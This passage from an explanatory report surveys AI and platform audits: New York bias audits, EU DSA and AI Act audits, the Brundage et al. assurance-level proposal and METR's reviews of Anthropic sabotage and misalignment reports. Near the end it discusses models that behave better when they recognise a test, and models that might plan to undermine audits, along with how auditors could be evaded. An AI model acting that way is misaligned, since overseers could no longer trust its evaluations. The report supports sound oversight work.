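There is a good case for a test this narrow. Anyone with the published counts can recalculate an impact ratio, and the results are public, unlike those in a SOC 2 report. Gerchick and colleagues could catch impossible ratios and random scores because employers had to post their audits. Similar errors in a confidential report might never be noticed. Pooled data and inconsistent comparison groups make the ratios less comparable than they look, but tighter rules on calculation and reporting could fix much of that. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits that lists each tool's version number and date of first use.

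Tighter rules would not help an applicant if the employer has decided that its tool is exempt. The employer makes that decision before any audit, and if it is wrong, it hires no auditor who might notice the mistake. Adding control checks to the bias audit would therefore solve only part of the problem. An auditor already working at Larkspur could ask for a list of all its hiring software, compare the list with invoices, and ask recruiters how much weight they give each score. To reach employers that never hire an auditor, the city would need another measure, such as requiring a short yearly declaration of the tools they use and their reasons for treating any as exempt. DCWP could check a random sample of these declarations.

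## The European Union: audits of large platforms and of AI providers' quality systems

An auditor under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) must check much more than New York's bias auditor, who only has to calculate one set of ratios. Article 37 requires every online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay an independent auditor each year to judge whether it meets its duties under the DSA, and they must publish the audit reports. These duties include handling reports of illegal content, labelling advertisements, explaining recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees), protecting minors and managing risks to society. Most of these duties are baseline controls.

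### How the audits work

The European Commission set the audit rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, explains that the auditor must reach a conclusion on each duty with reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. The conclusion takes one of three forms:

- "positive", if the platform complies
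- "positive with comments", if it complies but the auditor questions its benchmarks or recommends minor improvements
- "negative", if it does not comply

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the opinion is anything less than positive, the platform has a month to report how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. It may reject them, but must then explain why and propose another way to comply.

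Auditors must not have sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Platforms must give them access to data, staff, premises and computer systems, and must not interfere with the auditors' samples.

The regulation leaves most of the method to the auditor. Auditors can test the platform's controls, such as the approvals and quality checks applied to moderators' decisions, or they can check a sample of the decisions themselves, which they call substantive testing. Zornetta found that first-round auditors relied mainly on substantive testing. Many had little choice but to rely on it in the second round too, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). At the fashion retailer Zalando, for example, the controls were never good enough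 to support an opinion. A sample of correct decisions is good evidence about the period it came from, but if no control produced them, there is less reason to expect correct decisions the next year.

### One duty at X

The consultancy FTI Consulting carried out the first audit of the social network X, covering the year to 23 August 2024. Among other duties, the audit covered X's duty to explain content moderation in its terms and conditions, including the use of algorithms and human review. Article 14(1) of the DSA sets this duty and requires the explanation to be in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language".

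An auditor has to make those adjectives testable. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that FTI used readability tests and disclosed its benchmark. According to X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI found X partly compliant. The terms gave some information about restrictions but no specifics on algorithmic decisions or human review, and users had to follow several links to gather the rest. FTI recommended more readable text in a single, easily accessible section.

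Anyone can check this finding because X's terms are public, but it concerns only what X tells its users. X could rewrite its terms without changing how it moderates. FTI could not gather enough evidence to conclude whether X handled users' reports of illegal content promptly and objectively.

Elsewhere in the audit, a direct test by FTI showed that X was wrong about how its own system worked. X had told FTI that its tool for reporting illegal content was accessible only within the EU, but FTI tried the tool and found that it worked worldwide. This did not break the law.

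FTI also used its own definition of reasonable assurance, "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits. This sounds weaker than the regulation's "high but not absolute". Most other auditors used the international standard ISAE 3000, so "reasonable assurance" may be based on different amounts of evidence in different reports.

### Two rounds of opinions

Most platforms receive a negative overall audit opinion. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports out of 19 in the first round, while KPMG's chart shows 84%, or 16. Compact and KPMG may have counted reports with missing conclusions differently. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive opinion, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received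 no overall opinion.

The conclusions on individual duties look much better. KPMG reports that 72% of them were positive in the first round and 79% in the second, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%.

These results are compatible because there are so many duties. The scope of X's first audit listed 78, not counting codes of conduct. If each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of avoiding all of them would be:

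0.94^78 ≈ 0.008, or less than 1%

Failures cluster on certain platforms, so more platforms avoid them than an even spread would suggest. Even so, an overall "negative" opinion hardly distinguishes a platform with one late notification from one that ignores its risks. The Google Play audit that Google (2025) published addresses this by separating partial compliance from non-compliance and marking which problems Google had already fixed.

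Results also vary greatly between duties, as KPMG's second-round figures show.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks to society (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the documents behind that assessment (34(3)) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks (35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people who report content what was decided (16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

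Platforms do best on keeping documents, which is also the easiest of these duties to check. Auditors reach negative conclusions most often on the duty to notify people of decisions, perhaps because a missing or late message is easy to prove. The share of negative conclusions on this duty was 15% in the first round and has since risen. Auditors must use judgement to decide whether a platform has reduced a risk to elections, and they tend to answer with comments.

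The share of negative audit conclusions on recommender systems fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% depending on the duty. KPMG calls this a marked improvement, though it audits some of these platforms itself. The duties mostly require platforms to disclose how the system ranks content and to offer a version that does not profile the user, so a platform can meet them while its recommender still promotes harmful videos.

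### What researchers criticise

Holznagel's most basic complaint is that auditors let platforms define the criteria. Ernst & Young (EY), which audited Facebook, agreed in its contract not to give legal interpretations. Where the law says "without undue delay" or "frequently", EY cited Facebook's own definitions. Facebook allows itself 72 hours to decide a complaint, and counts a user as a frequent offender after seven infringements in a year. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* confirms that such benchmarks vary significantly between platforms. A platform with a lenient deadline could therefore get a better audit opinion than a faster one with a strict deadline. The audit reports do at least disclose the definitions, so a regulator can challenge them.

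The tests also seem thin. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of users' reports, EY wrote that it "inspected a submission". If that means one report, EY would have had a 50% chance of missing a fault that affected half of all reports. EY may have done more than it described, but readers cannot tell. For YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It did compare the recommender's documentation and code with YouTube's public description, which checks whether the description is accurate but does not show whether the recommender does harm.

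Risk management has the same problem. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all nineteen first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked that a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but none of those three said that a particular feature should have had one. Control checks in general have this weakness when the only criterion is that a process exists.

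The largest gaps in the audits are in areas the Commission is already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on fourteen of Facebook's duties because the Commission might hold contrary evidence. The European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms, advises its members to withhold conclusions in such cases. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this and points out that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. The firms have reason to worry about being contradicted. FTI found that X complied with its duty to give outside researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included this one. But such a disagreement also helps a regulator see where an auditor's evidence or reading of the law went wrong. Auditors who withhold a conclusion can still report the evidence they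 collected.

### X changes its auditor

FTI did give conclusions on the duties under investigation, and two were negative. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affected risks to society. X said it had a separate assessment of data risks but could not produce it. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. It had treated this policy purely as a safeguard and had not considered that the posts themselves might add to the risk.

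X refused to carry out the recommendations, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation and no negative conclusion on any other duty. BDO's overall opinion was still negative, which KPMG attributes to the number of open investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

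Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence. Only two of the nineteen platforms with two rounds of reports, X and AliExpress, changed theirs, so there is little sign that platforms in general are looking for lenient auditors. The case still shows that making an audit compulsory and public does not remove the conflict of interest that affects SOC 2 and AIUC-1. A regulator could reduce this conflict by appointing the auditor, or by requiring a new auditor to follow up every negative finding of the previous one.

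### Better criteria, and a chatbot

Some of the third-round reports are still missing, but there is progress on criteria. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now compare their own practice with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. A shared benchmark makes it easier for an auditor to reject a client's reasoning. Pornhub, for example, again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would send people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

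The audits will soon cover an AI product directly. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the added duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, specify that these duties, including the audit, apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The auditor will need to say where search ends and ordinary chat begins, and one conversation may include both, as when a shopper asks for a kettle and then for advice on depression.

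### Quality systems under the AI Act

Larkspur is far too small for the DSA's audits to apply. The EU's AI Act applies to companies of any size, and its heaviest duties depend on what a system is used for. Larkspur's CV-screening tool counts as high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though its customer-service agent normally would not. Most of the duties for the CV-screening tool fall on its provider, the vendor that developed it.

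Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, set down in written policies, procedures and instructions. It must contain at least thirteen elements:

- a strategy for complying with the Act, including how the provider manages changes to the system, and the technical standards it will apply
- procedures for design, for development and quality control, and for testing before, during and after development
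- procedures for managing data, from collection and labelling to storage and retention
- a risk management system, monitoring after sale, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents
- arrangements for communicating with authorities and customers, keeping records and securing resources, and a framework that sets out who is accountable for each of these matters

The provider may scale its quality management system to its size, as long as the system still protects people to the degree the Act requires. An ISO 42001 certificate covers much of what Article 17 requires, but it does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies. European harmonised standards written for the Act can create that presumption.

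An auditor could test nearly all of this, mostly with the methods used for Larkspur's deletion promise. To test the rule on changes, the auditor could sample released versions of the CV tool and look for their tests and approvals.

### Who checks the quality system

Providers check most high-risk systems themselves. The Act sets out two procedures, in Annex VI and Annex VII. Only the Annex VII procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products under EU law.

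| | Provider's own check (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system | The provider verifies that it meets Article 17 | The body assesses it, and assesses later changes |
| Technical documentation | The provider compares it with the Act's requirements | The body examines it, with access to training and test data where needed |
| Tests | The provider relies on its own | The body can demand more, or run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
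| The model | No outsider sees it | The body can obtain access to the trained model if other means of checking have failed |
| After approval | The provider monitors its own system | The body makes periodic audits and may test the system again |

Under Annex VII, the assessor checks the provider's controls and can also test the product, which an ordinary ISO 42001 auditor has no power to do. But Annex VII covers a narrow range of systems. Providers of systems for employment, education, credit scoring, policing, migration and most other listed uses follow Annex VI instead. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, may choose either annex if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they must use Annex VII. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the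 assessment required by those laws, which often involves a notified body.

The Act's preamble justifies this by citing certifiers' limited experience outside product safety, and presents it as a choice for the first phase. The reason is fair, since a notified body that does not understand hiring software would add cost and false confidence. But the vendor of Larkspur's CV tool can therefore sell it across the EU without any outsider having examined its data or controls. A national authority can demand the documents later, but this check is not automatic.

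A provider has less freedom than a New York employer to declare itself exempt. It may conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task, but it must document why. It can't claim this exemption if the system profiles people, as a tool that ranks applicants by experience and abilities would.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet, so this part of the AI Act, unlike the DSA's audits, has no results to judge. The duties for the listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by existing safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

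### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language model behind Larkspur's agent. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, but the Act does not require an outsider to take part.

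The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. The code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Besides running its own evaluations, the developer must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for these risks, except in two cases.

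In the first, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. A smaller version of an existing model might qualify if it scores no higher on relevant capability tests and the developer knows of no other difference that could raise the risk. The developer makes this comparison itself, which is reasonable for a slightly altered model, but after a long chain of such comparisons the latest model could be very different from any that an outsider has tested.

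In the second case, the developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for twenty working days, but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception suits a field with few experts, but it could also let a developer go ahead without an outside test because it offered evaluators too little time, money or access. In either case, the developer must justify the lack of an outside test in a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The AI Office can therefore ask to see the call and the terms offered.

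The code relies mostly on insiders to check governance. The developer must divide responsibility for overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that the process is adequate. An internal audit team can provide the assurance, with outside help "as appropriate". At least once a year, the developer must also assess whether its safety framework is adequate (design) and whether staff have followed it (operating effectiveness), and it may make both assessments itself.

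A signatory could therefore have outsiders test whether its model helps people make a pathogen, but have only its own staff check whether a manager can release the model before those tests are finished.

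## A proposal for graded audits of frontier developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an audit in which outsiders verify a frontier developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep, secure access to the developer's unpublished information for both tasks. If they checked only the claims, a developer could do well by claiming little. For example, it could say only that it thought about safety before a release, which the minutes of one meeting would confirm.

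The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. It does not cover Larkspur, which only builds on another firm's model, but Larkspur would still benefit. Its auditor had to rely on documents and the model developer's word about what happens to shoppers' messages. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model's developer.

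The 48 co-authors include staff from AIUC and from two organisations that test frontier models, METR and Apollo Research. All three organisations could gain work from the proposal, but their staff also know better than most how little outside testers usually get to see.

### Four kinds of risk

An audit of this kind would cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud
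- unintended system behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files
- information security, including theft of a model or of customers' data
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. The list covered everything except incidents with other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and incidents that did little harm. This is decent evidence that the list covers past harms, but it cannot show that the list will cover new kinds of harm. Brundage and colleagues left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, because they wanted risks an auditor can trace to something a company did or failed to do.

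For each category, the auditor would need both threat-specific tests and baseline control checks.

### Why testing the model is not enough

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a company that comes from treating one part of it as the whole. They describe four ways an auditor can make this mistake.

An auditor might find the public chatbot well guarded while the developer's own engineers use a stronger, unreleased model with fewer restrictions. Or the auditor might test the right model, but with filter settings that the developer relaxes a week later. Parts that are safe separately can also be harmful in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still do harm once other software links many of its actions together. The public service may also have strong logins while the developer leaves its weights,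 the numbers that make up a trained model, poorly protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

In all these cases, the auditor's finding is true of what the auditor examined but misleading about the company. To fix this, Brundage and colleagues propose examining digital systems, computing hardware and governance together.

Hardware may seem an odd thing for a safety auditor to count, but training a powerful model takes an enormous amount of computing, so complete records of chip use would reveal a model that the developer had not disclosed. The records have to be very complete, though. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and can account for 98% of their time over a year. The missing 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all year:

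2,000 × 31.5 million seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations

That is two and a half times the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. A report of a successful safety test is weaker evidence if its writer's bonus depended on the release date. Brundage and colleagues leave to future research the question of how to combine the three kinds of evidence into one judgement. Until there is an agreed method, two careful auditors could see the same records and disagree about the company.

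### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could report with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates in this table very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Main evidence | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
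| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; written statements | The auditor's own tests; interviews with key staff | The company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Repeats of some of the company's tests; records of actual releases | Unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
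| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety-related messages, with authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring; accounts of computing use; major decisions reviewed as they happen | The monitoring works, and nobody has tampered with the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records throughout; chips to take apart; premises at short notice | Separate teams that share no tools or data; rewards for whistleblowers | Nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the experts who designed the checks |

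Suppose a developer says that it never releases a model before its safety tests are finished. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the rule, asks a few senior people about it and tests the model. The auditor might then report, as in one of the proposal's examples, that three weeks of testing produced "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The auditor would notice a glaring contradiction between the rule and other documents, but probably not a release that quietly broke the rule. An AAL-1 audit therefore provides some evidence about the control's design and very little about its operating effectiveness. Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions would not call this an audit, and count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples.

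At AAL-2 the auditor takes the checklist for an actual release, compares the date of approval with the dates of the tests, and asks staff in different departments what happened. The auditor also repeats some of the tests and confirms that customers are getting the model that was tested. The auditor can then state that the developer followed its rule for this release, but should not extend that statement to releases the auditor did not examine. Developers make few enough major releases that an auditor can check all of those made in a year.

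An AAL-3 auditor would follow release decisions as they happened rather than wait for the paperwork, and could state that the developer had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Several accredited auditors would share the work, someone other than the developer would pay them, and an oversight body would read their unredacted reports.

AAL-4 is meant for readers who expect the developer to cheat whenever it can, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty. The auditors would treat the release log as a possible forgery and compare it with records the developer could not alter without detection.

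Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. That minimum is too low for baseline controls, because auditors below AAL-2 do not see enough records to tell whether staff follow the written rules.

### What stands in the way of the upper levels

In January, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

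The hardest part of an AAL-3 audit is showing that nothing important is missing from the evidence. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, for example. Sampling does not solve this problem, because a clean sample only limits how common failures can be, and even one theft would be serious. Rewards for whistleblowers and accounts of computing use would help. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about its private records without revealing them, might also help, but they still take too much computing to use at this scale.

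Secrecy is another obstacle, because auditors often need the same details that a thief or an attacker would want. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tested software that lets them run an evaluation without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

The auditors would also have to keep monitoring the company, and could work inside it with the same access as employees, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks. Embedding them needs no new technology, so parts of AAL-3 could begin now, but vetting enough people would be slow. Eventually auditors will have to rule out deception by the AI as well as by its makers. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought models were "at least a few months" from being able to plan sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, and a few months have now passed.

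### When findings expire

A SOC 2 report stays in circulation when the model changes. Brundage and colleagues propose instead that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changed materially, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it.

How often auditors check something would depend on how fast it changes. They would review governance, safety culture, release rules, incident response and general security in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release, further training of an existing model or a serious incident would each trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the system's behaviour, settings and patterns of use, and alert the auditors when any of these moved outside the limits they had approved.

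Yearly reviews alone would be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models appeared about every 110 days, so a yearly auditor would miss two or three releases. An AAL-2 audit could itself take as long as the gap between models. Threats also change quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. By November, it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which the AI did most of the work. An auditor who had fixed the year's plan in the summer would have been relying on outdated information about the risk.

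More frequent audits leave safety staff less time for safety work, because each round requires interviewing them. For sudden problems, Gomez and colleagues suggest reviews of six to eight weeks that give only limited assurance. Automated monitoring takes up less staff time, but someone then has to audit the monitoring system.

Nobody has settled what counts as a material change. If every adjustment cancels a finding, findings will expire within a week, but if only a new model does, the developer can relax a filter unnoticed. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

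### What outsiders examine today

Brundage and colleagues also surveyed the outside assessments that existed in December 2025. Assessors with inside information mostly measured what models could do in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and nuclear matters, and increasingly whether models tended to deceive. They seldom examined governance, and the survey found no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

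Controls that cover a whole platform also got little attention. A criminal may divide a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, so the developer needs a way to connect the accounts. A tester with special access cannot test such controls realistically, because the developer knows who is asking. The tester needs ordinary accounts and may have to break the terms of use, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith research.

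Conditions for testing the models themselves were often poor. Assessors rarely had more than a few weeks, sometimes had only days, and mostly had the same access as any paying customer. Some developers updated a model in the middle of a test, or switched to a weaker one when their servers were busy, without saying so. Public reports left out much of this. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentioned outside testers without naming them.

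There were exceptions. OpenAI showed outside experts unpublished drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and asked for criticism. Some developers had also passed SOC 2 examinations, which cover ordinary security but barely test how well model weights are protected.

The survey draws partly on its authors' experience and could have missed confidential work. Gomez and colleagues also found little evidence that outside assurance extended to governance or to compliance with developers' safety frameworks. The two papers are not fully independent, since Aidan Homewood co-wrote one and advised on the other. Still, both groups looked for such audits and found hardly any. One explanation is that developers had made few claims precise enough to verify. Another is that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI.

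### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, describes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) how those developers use outside assessors. An assessor may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The forum holds that these assessments complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. The paper does not cover wider auditing practices or checks of legal compliance.

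Brundage and colleagues agree with the Frontier Model Forum that audits cannot replace internal work, but they disagree about who should decide what outsiders see. In the forum's account, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep they go, and give them the minimum information necessary. There are good reasons for caution, since insiders know the systems best and details of a safeguard can help an attacker defeat it. But an assessor invited to test a model for biological risk will not check whether a manager released the previous model too early. The forum also concedes that documents show how a developer intended its safeguards to work rather than how they perform, which is a good argument for the control checks that the forum leaves out. Its members' position may also be shifting, since several large AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December,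 according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

Audits could also become box-ticking exercises. If auditors count signed release checklists, developers will make sure every checklist has a signature. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit general, letting the methods change with the technology, and having a body like the PCAOB inspect the auditors. These measures would help, but PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found financial auditors following procedures too mechanically.

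Cost matters most for small companies, some of which might drop a product rather than pay for an audit. The cost estimates may also be too low. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that a single METR investigation used $400,000 worth of AI computing, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues gave for an entire AAL-1 audit. OpenAI, whose agents METR was investigating, paid for the computing.

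Accounting shows the risk of such arrangements. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Andersen's judgement suffered. Insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay AI auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these alternatives because there is so little evidence on them, but they did want progress by the end of 2026. In September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) still described safety claims as resting entirely on evaluations by developers or by assessors they had chosen, and proposed a separate body to accredit and fund assessors.

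Changing who pays auditors would not end every dispute about their independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. A larger and more varied pool of auditors would address that complaint better than a levy would.

### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

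Under professional standards, a developer's internal audit team should have unrestricted access to information. Gomez and colleagues point out that incident records and technical logs show whether a control works in practice, but are more dangerous to leak than policies and organisation charts. A developer will therefore share the policies and charts most readily, although they provide the least evidence that controls work.

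Internal auditors can examine the rest without taking it outside the company's secure systems. They are also there all year, so they can check whether a fix lasts. An outside firm knows less about how the developer works and may struggle to tell whether a control works in practice or is only well described on paper. But internal auditors sometimes come from the teams they audit, and Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give the public credible assurance by itself.

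Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material could stay with the insiders, while the specialists relied on answers that the insiders had checked. This protects secrets, but the outsiders must then trust the people whose work they are supposed to check. Letting the specialists read the material in a supervised room, with no way to copy files, would often be better. OpenAI has already let Apollo Research read the normally hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models, for a limited time and in limited amounts.

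With this kind of access, outsiders could run many of the tests that Gomez and colleagues suggest for insiders. An auditor could check whether the safety framework has ever stopped or changed a release, since a framework that has never changed a decision may have no effect. The auditor could also search unredacted board minutes for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved objection, and compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the developer released the same model it had tested.

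Following up on an audit finding usually takes an insider. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical finding in which a company cannot investigate an incident because it has already deleted the conversations under its normal retention rule. Larkspur's thirty-day limit could easily cause the same problem. An outside auditor might report that deletion works perfectly and leave. Someone inside the company has to extend the limit for flagged conversations, tell shoppers about the exception, and check a few months later that staff are not flagging everything.

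## METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

Since Brundage and colleagues' survey, the nonprofit METR has published several reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI that touch on the companies' governance. Both took part voluntarily, so the reviews depend on what the companies are willing to offer.

### What the developers promised

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they promise to assess and limit severe risks from their models. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

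The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive role like chief risk officer.

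These scores grade written promises, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. Still, an auditor needs written criteria, and those in the frameworks are poor. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. If a company promises only that it "may consider" a pause, an auditor cannot show that it broke the promise.

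In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise an outside review about once a year. The reviewers were to check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. Suppose that before releasing a model, Anthropic must test whether it would help with weapons and have an executive sign the result. A reviewer who finds a test report and a signature, dated in the right order, can report full compliance, even if the test was so easy that a dangerous model would have passed it. Such a review gives some evidence of operating effectiveness but doesn't show whether the control would achieve its purpose.

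Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin objects that the new version drops Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also objects that a second, weaker framework sets no binding rules for models that Anthropic uses only in-house. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, since the field changes quickly, but once Anthropic drops a commitment, an auditor can no longer report the company for breaking it.

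### The first reviews

METR's reviews go beyond procedure. Its staff read a company's argument that some risk is low and report whether they believe it.

The first review, in October 2025, concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had released by that summer carried a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), then gave METR further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. METR agreed with the conclusion and, because it had both drafts, could also tell readers about the redactions in the public one.

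Anthropic revised its report several times during the process, and METR revised its review. An accountant would be uneasy about this, because a reviewer who helps improve an argument ends up partly judging their own work. The rules for ISO certifiers forbid consulting for the same reason. But METR's questions drew out evidence that the first draft lacked, which a reviewer who only gave a verdict at the end would not have obtained.

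The later reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly objected that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence of good behaviour. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR wrote a second version of its review to cover them.

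### The October 2026 review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a new report on the risks from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the part on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An auditor with this much access to Larkspur would have read the company's full account of how it deletes chats, including pages that customers never see, but would not have searched the database.

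The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims. The second column below lists evidence an auditor with wider access could use to test each one.

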